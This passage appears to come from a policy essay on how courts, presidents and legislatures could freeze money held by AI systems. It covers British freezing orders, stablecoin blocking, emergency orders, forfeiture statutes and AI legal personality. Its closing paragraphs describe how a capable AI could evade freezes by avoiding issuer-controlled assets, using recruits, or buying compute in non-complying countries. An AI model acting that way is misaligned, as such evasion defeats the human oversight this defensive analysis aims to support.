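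British freezing orders partly fill this gap, because they also cover money that someone intends to use for a crime. But the law again requires a person who has that intention. A stablecoin issuer is less constrained, because its terms of service let it block an address without proof of an offence. An AI system that kept its lawful earnings in stablecoins would therefore be easier to stop than one that kept stolen money in bitcoin.

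Some of this gap may be justified. The Law Commission notes that not every harm makes somebody liable, even when only humans are involved. Every existing freeze also requires stronger evidence than an official's worry about what a program might buy, and the person who deployed the program may have a good claim to what it earned.

### What a new order or statute could change

A president could act fastest, within hours if lawyers had already prepared the order, as they had for the Iran freeze of 1979. A similar order could declare an emergency over foreign threats from AI-controlled funds and block a class of assets without naming an owner. American banks, exchanges and issuers would have to comply at once.

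Opponents could argue that the threat did not come largely from abroad, or that a particular asset had no foreign interest. They could also cite the Supreme Court's tariff ruling and say that Congress had not clearly authorised such a new use of the power. The government would reply that the ruling did not limit its power to block property.

Drafting the order would also be difficult. Participants at the Clifford Chance meeting found no agreed definition of an "agent". A rule against funds under an AI system's control could cover every Coinbase customer who has connected an assistant. A narrower rule, limited to systems with no human behind them, would require officials to prove that no human was involved, and a blockchain address doesn't show who has the key.

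Congress could do more than a president. It could provide for forfeiture when an AI system does something that would be a crime if a person did it knowingly, and remove the requirement of a foreign interest. It could also require hosting companies to preserve and stop a program on a judge's order. A legislature can act quickly in an emergency. The British Parliament passed its urgent sanctions procedure less than three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Ordinary legislation is much slower. The GENIUS Act, for example, may take effect as late as 18 months after the president signed it.

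Giving AI systems legal personality is a more radical answer. The Law Commission lists filling gaps in liability as a reason for it, and the danger that developers would use AI systems as "liability shields" as a reason against. Courts and sanctions officials could name the AI system in their orders and listings, but the system would still hold the only key to its money. Personality would also presumably give the system the right to a hearing, a lawyer and a claim to the money, which could slow a freeze.

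### Naming an asset and controlling it

Those who think existing law is nearly sufficient can point out that an authority can already detain a ship, or freeze a British bank account or a stablecoin, without knowing the owner. AI agents mainly pay in stablecoins, so an issuer can usually stop their payments too. Even an AI system with its own bitcoin must eventually spend it, and if it buys computing power, the seller is likely to be a company with an address and a bank account.

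The opposing argument is that a court can describe an asset exactly and still have no power over it. The Binance thieves could still spend their bitcoin after lawyers had sent notices of the court's orders to the wallets that held it. A capable AI system would identify assets that have an issuer and try to avoid them. It could buy computing power at any hour, through a recruit or from a seller in a country that ignores American orders.

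Nearly all the money that AI agents are known to handle today passes through firms that can refuse to move it, so an AI system's lack of legal identity should seldom prevent a freeze. But the systems that people have most reason to fear would not use such firms, and changing bitcoin's legal status would not stop the network from processing a validly signed transaction. Against such a system, investigators would probably achieve more by finding the computer it runs on, or the people who sell it services, than by adding its cryptocurrency address to a sanctions list.
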